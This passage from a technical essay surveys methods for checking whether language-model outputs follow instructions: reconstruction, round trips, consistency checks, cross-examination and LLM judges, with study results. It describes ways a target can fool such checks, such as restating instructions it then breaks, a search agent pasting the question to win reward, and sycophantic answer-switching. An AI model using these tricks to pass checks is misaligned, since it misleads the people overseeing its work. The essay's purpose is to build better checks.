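Accuracy was lower when ChatGPT compared whole texts than when it didn't check its answers. Missing an error doesn't change accuracy, so the drop must come from false alarms that led ChatGPT to replace right answers with wrong ones. Whole-text comparison also missed real differences. In one problem, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3, but in the reconstruction she wants to group all the items. ChatGPT judged the two problems equivalent when it compared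 them whole, but found the difference when it compared their conditions.

The most useful result for anyone building a guard comes from a smaller test, in which Xue and colleagues took 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered wrongly, sorted the errors by hand, and counted how often the method found the cause.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 5 | 1 |
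| Invented a condition | 16 | 15 |
| Misread the question | 5 | 3 |
| Other, such as a calculation error | 0 | 55 |

The method found 26 of the 45 errors it was designed to find, or 58%, and no errors of other kinds. A solution with an arithmetic error still uses the right conditions, so the reconstruction matches the original. All 100 answers were wrong, so the false alarm rate can't be measured from this sample.

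The detection could have been much better. When people wrote the feedback instead, ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K. The method also uses many more tokens than generating a single solution. One run averaged 1,831 tokens per problem, about ten times as many.

### When many instructions fit the same output

Arithmetic suits reconstruction because a worked solution uses nearly every condition in the problem. In many writing tasks, the output reveals less about the instructions. In the contract summary example, the user set a limit of 100 words and banned naming the two companies. If the target writes a good summary of 85 words, with no names and the right notice period, a guard that sees only this text might infer the instruction "Summarise this supply contract in a short paragraph." It can't tell whether the limit was 90, 100 or 150 words. It also can't tell that the user banned names, because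 a writer might leave them out anyway.

Comparing conditions now flags two requirements as overlooked in a summary that breaks no rule. If the guard ignored missing conditions and flagged only contradictions, it would pass this summary, but it would probably also pass one that names Northfield Mills. The natural reconstruction of that text is a request to summarise the contract, with no instruction to name the companies. Both summaries lead to much the same reconstruction, so the check can't tell which one broke the rule against naming the companies.

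Yehuda and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. If many questions share an answer, the reconstructions scatter and the score falls, even though the answer is right. An, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Search*, use a formula that makes the problem precise. They train agents that search for information, and measure how much the record of a search, T, reveals about the question, Q:

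I(Q; T) = H(Q) − H(Q | T)

H(Q) is the uncertainty about the question Q before seeing the record T, and H(Q | T) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Similarly, reconstructing instructions from any output is reliable only when the remaining uncertainty is close to zero. That uncertainty stays high for the ban on names, however well the target performs the task.

A convincing reconstruction is weak evidence that the model understood its instructions, because models can write a plausible instruction for many kinds of text. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to turn web pages into training data. It makes sense to use reconstruction only for requirements that can be inferred from the output, such as the kind of task, the subject, and the quantities in a calculation, and to check limits and prohibitions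 directly against the output.

### Round trips for code

A *round trip* tests whether the original content, rather than the instructions, can be recovered from the output. A model transforms the content, a model reverses the transformation, and the guard compares the result with the original. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had models describe a piece of code in words and then write new code from the description. The round trip succeeds if the new code does the same thing as the old. Models' success rates correlated strongly with their scores on existing coding tests, which supports using round trips to compare models. But a guard has to judge individual outputs, and a correlation across models doesn't show that a failed round trip means a particular output is bad.

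When the reconstructed instructions don match the originals, the error may be in the reconstruction rather than the output. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tested whether 15 models of up to 33 billion parameters could work through compression programs forwards and backwards without running them. The models often handled each direction on its own but failed the complete round trip. They failed even on run-length encoding, which replaces a run of identical characters with the character and a count. A check that relied on a model with this weakness would flag some correct outputs as wrong.

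When the output is a program, the guard can run it instead of reconstructing the instructions. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, generate test inputs from the specification, run the program on them, and ask a model whether each result is what the specification requires. They don't show the model the code, because a model that sees it tends to follow what the code does instead of working out what it should do. In one example, a program wrongly named Bob the winner of a coin game. A model that read the code accepted this answer, while a model that saw the input and the result but not the code found the mistake. Compared with showing a model the code and asking for a verdict, the method improved the Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement with the true labels, by up to 39%. The guard doesn't have to guess the instructions because it works from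 the real specification, but it rejects any input that crashes the program, so it can lose evidence of a real bug.

### The copying trap

A target can make its instructions easy to reconstruct by restating them, even if it doesn't follow them. Suppose a summary begins, "Here is a summary in under 100 words that does not name the parties." The guard can recover the instructions perfectly from that sentence, even if the next sentence names both parties. The guard should remove such openings before reconstructing the instructions.

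An and colleagues had the same problem when training search agents, which they reward when a second model can reconstruct the user's question from the record of the agent's searches. Suppose the question is about the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. If the agent looks up the building's structural engineer instead, the reconstructed question will be about the engineer, and the reward will be low. But an agent could paste the whole question into its first search and earn a high reward without finding anything.

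To prevent this, An and colleagues hide the agent's final answer from the second model and replace names in the search queries with general labels such as "location". An agent trained this way averaged 60.6% on seven sets of questions, compared with 54.5% when the queries kept their names. Showing both the names and the final answer gave 56.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the names. These figures measure the effect of the method on training and don't show how well it detects bad outputs.

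Laban and colleagues faced a more extreme version of this problem in their study of delegated editing. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, along with pairs of editing tasks in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a new session, merges them back into date order. A perfect model would restore the original, but a model that ignored both instructions and returned the accounts unchanged would also have scored 100%. After ten such round trips, three of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

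As a precaution, the researchers chose edits that change existing content, because a model can undo a mere addition by deleting it. They also sampled 12,409 editing steps from all the models and every range of scores, and had GPT-5.4, itself one of the tested models, compare the instruction with the documents before and after each step. GPT-5.4 put each step into one of eight categories, including fully attempted, partly attempted, cosmetic changes only and not attempted. It judged whether the model had tried, not whether it had succeeded, because small trials had shown that effort was easier to judge.

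Models attempted the edit at least partly in 93.8% of steps. In 3.0%, they returned the document unchanged, produced almost nothing or wrote something unrelated. Even among the round trips with the lowest scores, 82.3% of steps were real attempts, so most of the damage came from edits that models attempted but got wrong.

Partial work is harder to dismiss. It accounted for 16.7% of all steps and 9.5% of steps in round trips with near-perfect scores. A half-finished edit is easier to reverse than a complete one, so Laban and colleagues warn that their scores may be slightly too high, in which case the true corruption is above 25%.

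A guard that uses round trips needs to check the middle document as well as the final one. A program can catch an unchanged copy by comparing the middle document with the input. To catch a half-finished edit, the guard has to compare the middle document with the instruction.

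## Comparing answers across wordings, samples and models

A *consistency check* compares several answers to the same task and treats disagreement as a warning. If two prompts ask for the same thing and the target interprets them differently, at least one interpretation is wrong. The guard can run this check without an answer key and without inferring the instructions from the output.

Disagreement between two answers doesn't show which is wrong, and both can be. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, gave ChatGPT a problem about a restaurant that gets 6 reservations a night, each for two $5 meals and a $5 bottle of wine, and opens two days a week. ChatGPT calculated weekly takings of $240 when the owner was named Tom and $108 when the owner was named Kanan. The correct answer is $180, because each reservation brings in $15 and there are twelve a week.

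Some disagreement between answers is harmless. Two good summaries of a contract will use different words, so a guard should compare only what the instructions specify, such as whether the summary names a company.

### Three ways to get more answers

Every consistency check follows the same four steps:

1. The guard collects the target's answer and several others.
2. It decides which answers agree.
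3. It puts matching answers into groups and measures how spread out they are.
4. If the spread exceeds a threshold, it flags the output.

There are three common ways to collect the other answers:

- *Resampling* sends the same prompt to the target again, with randomness switched on.
- *Rewording* has a model write new versions of the prompt, discards any that change the meaning, and sends the rest to the target. Randomness is best switched off, so that only the wording varies.
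- *Cross-model comparison* sends the prompt to one or more other models.

Zhao and colleagues measured the spread in two ways:

agreement = (other answers that match the original) / (n − 1)

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_m log p_m)

Here n is the number of answers, including the original, and p₁ to p_m are the shares of answers in each of the m groups. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, ten split six to four have 0.67, and ten different answers have 2.30.

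Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating the original, before any comparisons. Comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 calls to a model. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of calls by comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group of matching answers, which takes only nine calls if all the answers agree. Rewording the prompt also requires calls to write the new versions and check their meaning.

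Each design can expose a different kind of error.

| Design | What disagreement suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | A random error | An error the target repeats |
| Rewording | Sensitivity to wording | An error that survives every wording |
| Cross-model comparison | An error specific to one model | An error the models share |

To tell these causes apart, the guard has to change one thing at a time. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this by measuring the spread of answers over ten samples of one prompt, then over 30 wordings with randomness off, and then between models. If resampled answers agree but reworded ones don't, more samples of the original prompt won't help.

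That pattern seems to be common. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), for 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they were samples from the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, answers from Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B disagreed in 6.6% of cases across repeated samples and 17.2% across different wordings. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that chose nearly the same genes from a dataset each time they received the same prompt, but different ones when the wording changed. The two wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so part of that change may have been justified.

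Deciding whether answers agree can introduce errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy appeared to drop from 80% to 14% because the scoring program read only the first character of each output, which was the start of a sentence instead of an answer letter. Searching the same outputs for a stated final answer raised measured accuracy to 76%. A check with a similar fault would count matching answers as different.

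### What rewording reveals

Zhao and colleagues compared rewording with resampling on six sets of questions. They measured how well each method ranked wrong answers as riskier than right ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Rewording did better on five of the six sets for both ChatGPT and GPT-4, but resampling did better on five of the six for Llama 2 13B.

Some of these tests barely changed the wording. The multiple-choice tests only reordered the options, and the arithmetic tests only replaced people's names. One of the largest gains for ChatGPT, from 14% to 41% on school science questions, came from reordering options. That gain may therefore reflect the position bias that distorts multiple-choice comprehension tests more than any trouble with the wording.

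#### Cousin prompts

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, studied instructions instead of factual questions. They started with IFEval, a collection of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. For each prompt they made nine *cousin prompts*, close relatives of the original, and called the expanded collection IFEval++. There are three cousins of each type:

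- a rephrasing, which asks for the same thing in other words;
- a prompt with an added requirement that doesn't conflict with the original ones;
- a prompt with a changed requirement or task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400".

Their measure, reliable@k, gives a test case 1 if the model passes all k prompts and 0 if it fails any:

reliable@k = 1 if passes = k, otherwise 0

They averaged this over the 541 cases for 46 models. GPT-5, the most reliable, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of cases, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

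Part of this drop is expected, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing on every prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 66% of cases. It did better than that, so its failures must cluster in particular test cases. Clustered failures are harder to detect with a consistency check, because a model that fails a requirement under every wording gives consistent answers.

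The rephrasings matter most for a guard, because the other cousin prompts change the task. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases. In another 5.5%, it passed the original but failed at least one rephrasing, compared with 16.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. A guard that flagged the original output whenever a rephrasing failed would raise a false alarm in each of those cases. Such disagreement is better evidence that the model is unreliable on a requirement than that a particular output is bad.

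#### The same word count in different words

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied only how the prompt worded a requirement. They wrote 100 short tasks that called for an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and had 13 models answer each task three times in each wording. The table covers 11 of the models because the two Gemini models' saved outputs were unusable for this comparison.

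| Wording | Exact length | Average error, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 2.96 |

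In a second set of wordings, "Use no word count except N" had the lowest compliance, at 18.7%. Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain these differences. In a test of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence also cut compliance, from 54.9% to 36.7%. When the requirement was strict JSON, a structured data format, the "avoid" wording had the highest compliance, at 20.6%, compared with 13.1% for the positive wording.

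All five human readers agreed that "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" both require exactly N words, but the models' compliance was 12.2 percentage points lower with the second wording.

A guard shouldn't treat every one of these failures as a misreading. Near misses are probably miscounts, and awkward phrasing may make counting harder. An average error of nearly three words, when the targets are between 5 and 12, is harder to explain as miscounting. Some models probably misread "Avoid using any number of words other than N" or ignored it. Zhan and colleagues didn't ask the models what the instruction required, so their results can't distinguish misreading it from ignoring it.

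### Adding a neutral sentence

Rewording can change the meaning of a prompt by accident. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoid this by leaving the prompt as it is and putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace begins with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. The remark shouldn't affect the answer, so any change in the answers suggests that the model wasn't sure of them. The measure, called cross-contextual consistency or C3, is:

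C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original prompt, answers to the prompts with added sentences)

D is the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers for each set, so each check uses 60 answers. They tested 16 models on six datasets and compared C3 with resampling and rewording. The table gives AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Dataset | Resampling | Rewording | C3 |
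|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

C3 did best on every dataset, though in four of the six it beat resampling by less than 0.04. Rewording did slightly worse than resampling on every dataset, which contradicts Zhao and colleagues' results for the GPT models. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to paraphrases that depart from the original meaning. Rewording produces more disagreement, but some of it comes from the paraphrases and is not evidence about the original answer.

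All three methods were weak on statistics questions. Wu and colleagues call many of these questions "biased", meaning that models kept giving the same wrong answer whatever sentence came first. None of the datasets tests whether a model followed several writing instructions, so the scores may not carry over to a task like the contract summary.

### Bringing in other models

A second model can expose an error that the target always repeats. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes developers who used a model to translate old programs into another programming language and accepted a wrong translation without noticing. They found the mistake only because they tried a second model to save money, and its version behaved differently. The paper treats disagreement between models as a strong reason to look more closely, but agreement as weak evidence that an output is right, since models share training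 data and habits.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, combined other models with rewording. Their system, FINCH-ZK, works as follows:

1. It writes several variants of the prompt, including rephrasings and versions that split the question into parts.
2. It sends randomly chosen variants to randomly chosen models, usually collecting ten answers.
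3. It splits the target's answer into sentences.
4. A judge model compares each sentence with each of the other answers and scores the pair 0 if the answer supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither.
5. The system takes a weighted average of each sentence's scores and flags the whole answer if any sentence scores too high.

In one case, the target wrote that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport received his doctorate from Berkeley. The system flagged that sentence because the degree was from Brandeis, and it passed the other ten sentences.

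Goel and colleagues tested the system on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had marked the errors. Of the answers it flagged, 84% contained errors, and it caught 53% of all the answers with errors. SelfCheckGPT, which resamples a single model, caught about the same share but raised more false alarms, since only 74% of the answers it flagged contained errors.

Using several models contributed only part of this, and the choice of judge mattered more. When one model supplied all the samples, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 65% to 62%. Replacing the judge with Llama 4 Scout raised the score to 76%.

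With ten samples, the system's check of an answer from Claude 4 Sonnet cost 36 times as much as producing the answer, though it took only 1.7 times as long because many calls ran at once. Using three samples and fewer, larger calls to the judge reduced the cost to eight times that of producing the answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a cheaper approach that avoids generating and comparing complete answers. A second model reads the target's answer, and the guard measures how improbable the words are according to that model.

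FINCH-ZK looks mainly for factual and reasoning errors. If a contract summary named Northfield Mills despite an instruction not to name companies, the other answers that FINCH-ZK compares it with might well support every sentence, because the company is a party to the contract. Catching the broken rule would require checking whether each answer names a company.

### When every answer shares the same misreading

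Stable answers can all be wrong in the same way. In the contract example, the target takes "the parties" to mean the two people who signed. A guard that tries several variations and checks whether each summary names the companies could find that they all do, so the answers would be consistent even though the target misunderstood the instruction.

| What the guard sends | Does the summary name the companies? | Result |
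|---|---|---|
| The original prompt, five more times | Yes, every time | Agrees |
| "Keep the parties anonymous" | Yes | Agrees |
| "Leave out the names of the two people who signed" | Yes | Agrees |
| "Leave out the names of the two companies" | No | Disagrees |

The first two variations keep the word that the target misread, so they can't expose the problem. The other two replace it, which requires the guard to interpret "the parties". If the guard makes the same mistake as the target, it will write only the third version, and the outputs will all agree. If it is uncertain, it can send both the third and fourth versions. The original output matches the summary that leaves out only the signatories' names, which shows how the target interpreted the rule. The guard or the user can then decide whether that interpretation is right.

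Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well resampling detects errors that a model repeats. They collected 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question and separated errors that stayed the same across samples from errors that varied. The entropy of the answers detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models. For repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so resampling may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

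Comparing answers with another model's is more useful here. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. However, these were factual errors, and the overlap may be larger for misreadings because an ambiguous instruction could easily mislead several models in the same way.

### Cross-examining the target

A guard can also look for contradictions by asking the target different questions about what it wrote. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *LM vs LM*, modelled on the cross-examination of a witness. The examination has three stages:

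1. The examiner model reads a claim from the target's output and writes questions about it, which the target answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
3. It decides whether the claim is correct.

In one example, the target claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage is, the target named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. The same method could catch the summary that gives the notice period as 30 days. The examiner might ask when a company that gives notice on 1 March can leave. If the target answers 30 April, it has contradicted its summary.

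Cohen and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions. ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times, and the majority verdict decided whether the claim was rejected. This caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the rejected claims were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims. Each examination used six or seven questions on average, so three examinations take far more computation than one extra answer.

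Cohen and colleagues credit much of the success to follow-up questions, but in their GPT-3 results, repeating the examination appears to have helped more. Removing the follow-ups from a single full examination lowered the F1 score by no more than one point on three of the four datasets. Taking the majority verdict of three full examinations, instead of relying on one, raised the score by four to ten points on all four.

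The method fails when the target's wrong answers are consistent with each other. For example, one target output stated that an octahedron has eight vertices. The target's answers to the examiner's questions repeated that number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Those numbers are correct for a cube, but an octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. Among the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read by hand, about 80% of those in which the examiner accepted a false claim contained at least one wrong answer from the target.

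#### When the questioning changes the answer

Cross-examination can also create a contradiction, because models sometimes change an answer when a user insists that it is wrong. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with extended reasoning switched off. They asked each question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer three times with lines such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". For questions with a known solution, X was always wrong.

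How often the models ended up with the user's answer depended mostly on how hard it was to check:

| Type of question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue rules out the answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The style of pressure made little difference. Across all tasks, plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than bad arguments or emotional appeals. Of the models that ended up with the user's answer, 84% had switched after the first push, so even one leading question can make a check unreliable.

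A change of answer under pressure is still some evidence that the original answer was unreliable. On the harder puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't reliably solve the puzzle, compared with 3.5% when they could. So a model that changed its answer usually didn't have a sound one to begin with. But a guard that checked only for changes would wrongly flag sound answers when a model gave in on a puzzle it could solve. On personal choices, which have no right or wrong answer, a change is almost no evidence about reliability.

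Two of the models also took the test at maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle. Where maximum reasoning is too expensive, the guard can at least word its questions neutrally. "May the summary name the companies?" is neutral, whereas "Are you sure the summary may name the companies?" suggests that the answer is no.

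## Checking the output against each instruction

A guard can also leave the target alone and test the finished output against each requirement. It has no need to infer the instructions from the output or to collect extra answers, and it can't talk the target out of a sound answer, because it never asks the target anything. The check has four steps:

1. The guard extracts the constraints from the instructions and writes each one as a separate statement about the output.
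2. It classifies each constraint as *countable*, meaning that a program can decide it, or *semantic*, meaning that someone has to read the text.
3. It sends the countable constraints to code and the semantic ones to an LLM judge.
4. It combines the verdicts according to the logic of the instructions and flags the output if the result is a failure.

Suppose the user who wants the contract summary also asks for it to be in plain language and to give the notice period if either company can end the contract early. The target writes a 112-word summary.

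| Constraint | Type | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | Countable | A program counts the words | Broken |
| Names neither company | Countable | A program searches for both names | Met |
| Gives the notice period, if there is one | Semantic | A judge compares the summary with the contract | Met |
| Uses plain language | Semantic | A judge reads the summary | Met |

The rule for combining the verdicts is:

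pass = short AND no names AND (can end early → gives notice period) AND plain language

The arrow means "if … then", so a summary of a contract with no early exit would pass without mentioning a notice period. Here the length alone makes the output fail.

A search for "Northfield Mills" won't find a phrase like "the county's largest flour mill", which identifies the company just as well, so the guard should send that constraint to a judge too. The judge needs the contract as well as the summary. If it sees only a summary with no notice period, it can't determine whether the target failed to follow the rule or the contract had no early exit.

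The first step also depends on the guard's own interpretation. If the guard misinterprets "the parties" the same way the target did, it will search for the wrong names.

### Dividing the work between code and a model

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a system that automates all four steps. A language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that connects them. It then writes a short Python program to check each countable constraint and a short prompt for a judge to assess each semantic one. If a program crashes, the model has three attempts to repair it. If they all fail, the model judges the constraint directly. Finally, Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the verdicts, and the system reports which constraint failed and why.

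They tested it on 820 outputs from English writing tasks with two to ten constraints each, and 429 of the outputs broke at least one constraint. The table gives detection and false alarm rates for GPT-4.1, calculated from their error counts.

| Method | Bad outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads everything | 19% | 1% |
| The same, with an automatically improved prompt | 90% | 44% |
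| Three judge roles debate the verdict | 73% | 15% |
| NSVIF, with a judge for every constraint | 81% | 13% |
| Full NSVIF, with code for countable constraints | 95% | 5% |

The main result is an F1 score of 94.8% for NSVIF and 69.1% for the single judge. The single judge's score makes it look better than it was, because F1 was calculated with sound outputs as the positive class. The judge was nearly useless for catching bad outputs, since it passed 347 of the 429. Many of them had the right topic and tone but missed a word count, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them.

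The last two rows of the table differ only in the use of code, which cut the false passes from 81 to 23. However, the test suits code well because eight of its ten constraint types are countable. The other two, topic and tone, are among the easier semantic ones. I expect a much smaller gain for tasks with mostly semantic constraints.

In all 23 false passes, GPT-4.1 had changed the output while copying it into the checking program, and the changed version met the constraints. Letting the program read the original output directly should prevent this. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 came from wrong verdicts on tone or topic and four from programs that the model couldn't get to work. Only one came from a constraint that the model had invented during extraction.

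Classification was the weak step for a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. It extracted every constraint correctly from 734 of the 820 instructions but misclassified at least one in 508 of them. For example, it might test whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". Its F1 score was 37.3% with NSVIF, compared with 66.6% when it judged the whole output. Anyone using a small model to check outputs would do better to classify the constraints by hand where the instructions allow it.

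Knowing which constraint failed also makes repair easier. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and let it try again. With NSVIF's explanations, it followed each of the nine in fewer than five attempts. When told only that its output had failed, it still hadn't followed three of them after 15 attempts.

#### Learning the checks from examples

A company that produces thousands of similar summaries can build its checks once and reuse them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, describe a way to do this from a set of outputs that already carry a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". A model writes several small sets of Python checks, and the system runs them on the labelled outputs. A second call to the model studies examples of false passes and false alarms and suggests changes, and a third rewrites the checks. The system repeats this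 20 times, each time choosing which set to improve by a score:

score = F1 + α × (bonus for sets it has rarely tried) − β × (number of checks) + γ × (1 if the set gets more than half of both classes right, otherwise 0)

The weights α, β and γ vary by task. The final sets contained only one to six checks. The code can't interpret prose, so a model first extracts the facts the checks need, such as the final answer or the list of steps. If the model extracts a fact incorrectly, the code will check the wrong information.

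The largest reported gain was on a test of calling software functions, where GPT-5.4 raised the F1 score of its checks from 30.1% to 85.1%. That gain is measured against the model's own first draft of the checks, so it doesn't show whether the final checks beat an LLM judge. On IFBench, a collection of instructions with checkable constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved its checks from 29.4% to 81.5%, but GPT-5.4 improved its own only from 28.5% to 42.6%.

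These scores come from the same outputs that guided the search, so Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tried the finished checks on another model's answers to the same tasks. Gemini's checks for IFBench still did well, at 79.5%, but GPT-5.4's checks for function calls fell from 85.1% to 49.7%, the same score as its first draft. Checks built this way need fresh labelled outputs whenever the target model changes.

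The checks also helped the target model itself. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft before answering, its accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7%.

### How accurate judges are

Code can't decide whether a text is polite or whether it covers the right topic, so the quality of many guards depends on the judge. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) provide an early baseline in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. Their test set, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B that experts checked for errors. They asked 12 models only whether each response contained an error.

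The best models missed most errors. A newer version of GPT-4 caught 60% of the older version's errors when the task was to write a maths problem that met several requirements, but only 12% in fact-checking and 13% in deciding whether a question had an answer. When it reported an error, it was right 88% to 95% of the time. Human experts averaged an F1 score of 95.7%. Taking a majority vote among models didn't help, and neither did giving the judge written steps to follow.

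Later researchers gave judges narrower questions:

- Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, had people label 653 constraints in 141 responses as met, partly met or broken. A small Qwen model wrote the responses, so the errors are natural ones.
- Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 3,486 single requirements with natural responses. They kept only cases on which four judge models had disagreed when they marked the whole list of requirements at once. If the four agreed on a second, closer look, the case went into the easy set of 2,034. If not, two stronger models had to agree on a label, which gave the hard set of 1,452.
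- Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each write one answer that obeyed the constraint and one that deliberately broke it.
- Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *TOD-ProcBench*, used customer-service conversations and nested rules, such as how long each class of member has to return a purchase. A model rewrote 1,982 proper replies so that each broke a rule, which gave 3,964 replies in all.

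| Test | Measure | Typical judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 59% | 64% |
| Pan and colleagues, easy set | Balanced accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| Pan and colleagues, hard set | Balanced accuracy | 71% | 85% |
| Canaverde and colleagues | Accuracy | 93% | 95% |
| Ghazarian and colleagues | Accuracy | 71% | 76% |

"Typical" means the median of the judges tested. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. A judge guessing at random would score about 50% on the other measures.

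Lee and colleagues' results show why plain accuracy can mislead. Of their 653 constraints, 555 were met, so a judge that approved everything would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the 11 judge set-ups beat that figure, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. Macro-F1 shows a clearer difference. A judge that approved everything would score 31%, while the best judge on this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 64%. Most judges marked partly met constraints as met more often than they labelled them correctly. This is a weakness in a safeguard, because a hurried user is likely to overlook a partly followed rule.

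Canaverde and colleagues' judges look far better, and they erred in the other direction. All four caught at least 98% of the broken constraints but rejected 9% to 15% of the answers that were supposed to obey. The high catch rate may partly reflect an easier test, because an answer written to break a rule probably breaks it blatantly, and the researchers had removed constraints on which judges tended to disagree. They inspected only some of the answers by hand, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

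Even so, false alarms become more likely when an output must satisfy several constraints. GLM-4.7, the most accurate of these judges, rejected 8.9% of the compliant answers. If it judged all four constraints on a perfect contract summary and its mistakes were independent, it would flag the summary 31% of the time (1 − 0.911⁴). Using code for the word limit and the name search would cut this to 17%.

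In the hard set, two widely used judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each scored 56%, barely better than chance. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, but it was one of the two models whose agreement decided the labels, so Gemini 3 Pro's 83% is a fairer top score. Pan and colleagues also had people label 160 cases from both sets, and these people agreed with the official labels on 85% of them. A guard would face easier cases on average, because this collection leaves out every case on which the four judges agreed from the start.

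Progress since 2024 is hard to measure because none of the four later tests reuses the ReaLMistake responses. Judges now seem to catch blatant violations reliably, and the newest models do well on some disputed cases, but subtle and partial failures remain a problem. The question has also changed from "is anything wrong?" to "does this text meet this requirement?", which appears to account for part of the improvement.

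### Making the judge's job easier

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of narrower questions. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63% when it judged a whole list of requirements in one call without explaining itself. This rose to 70% when it gave reasons before its judgments, and to 82% when it also judged each requirement separately. The last method needs a separate call for every requirement and produces more text.

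Giving the judge less to read can help as much. *LIFT* (2026) compares two ways of asking a judge about a single constraint, using 305 human-labeled examples. The judge sees either the full request and response or only the part of the response that the constraint governs, such as the opening paragraph. The narrower view raised macro-F1 by 11 to 19 points, and the weakest judge with it beat the strongest judge without it. So if the user wants the notice period in the first sentence of the summary, the guard should show the judge only that sentence. A ban on names governs the whole text, so narrowing the view can't help there.

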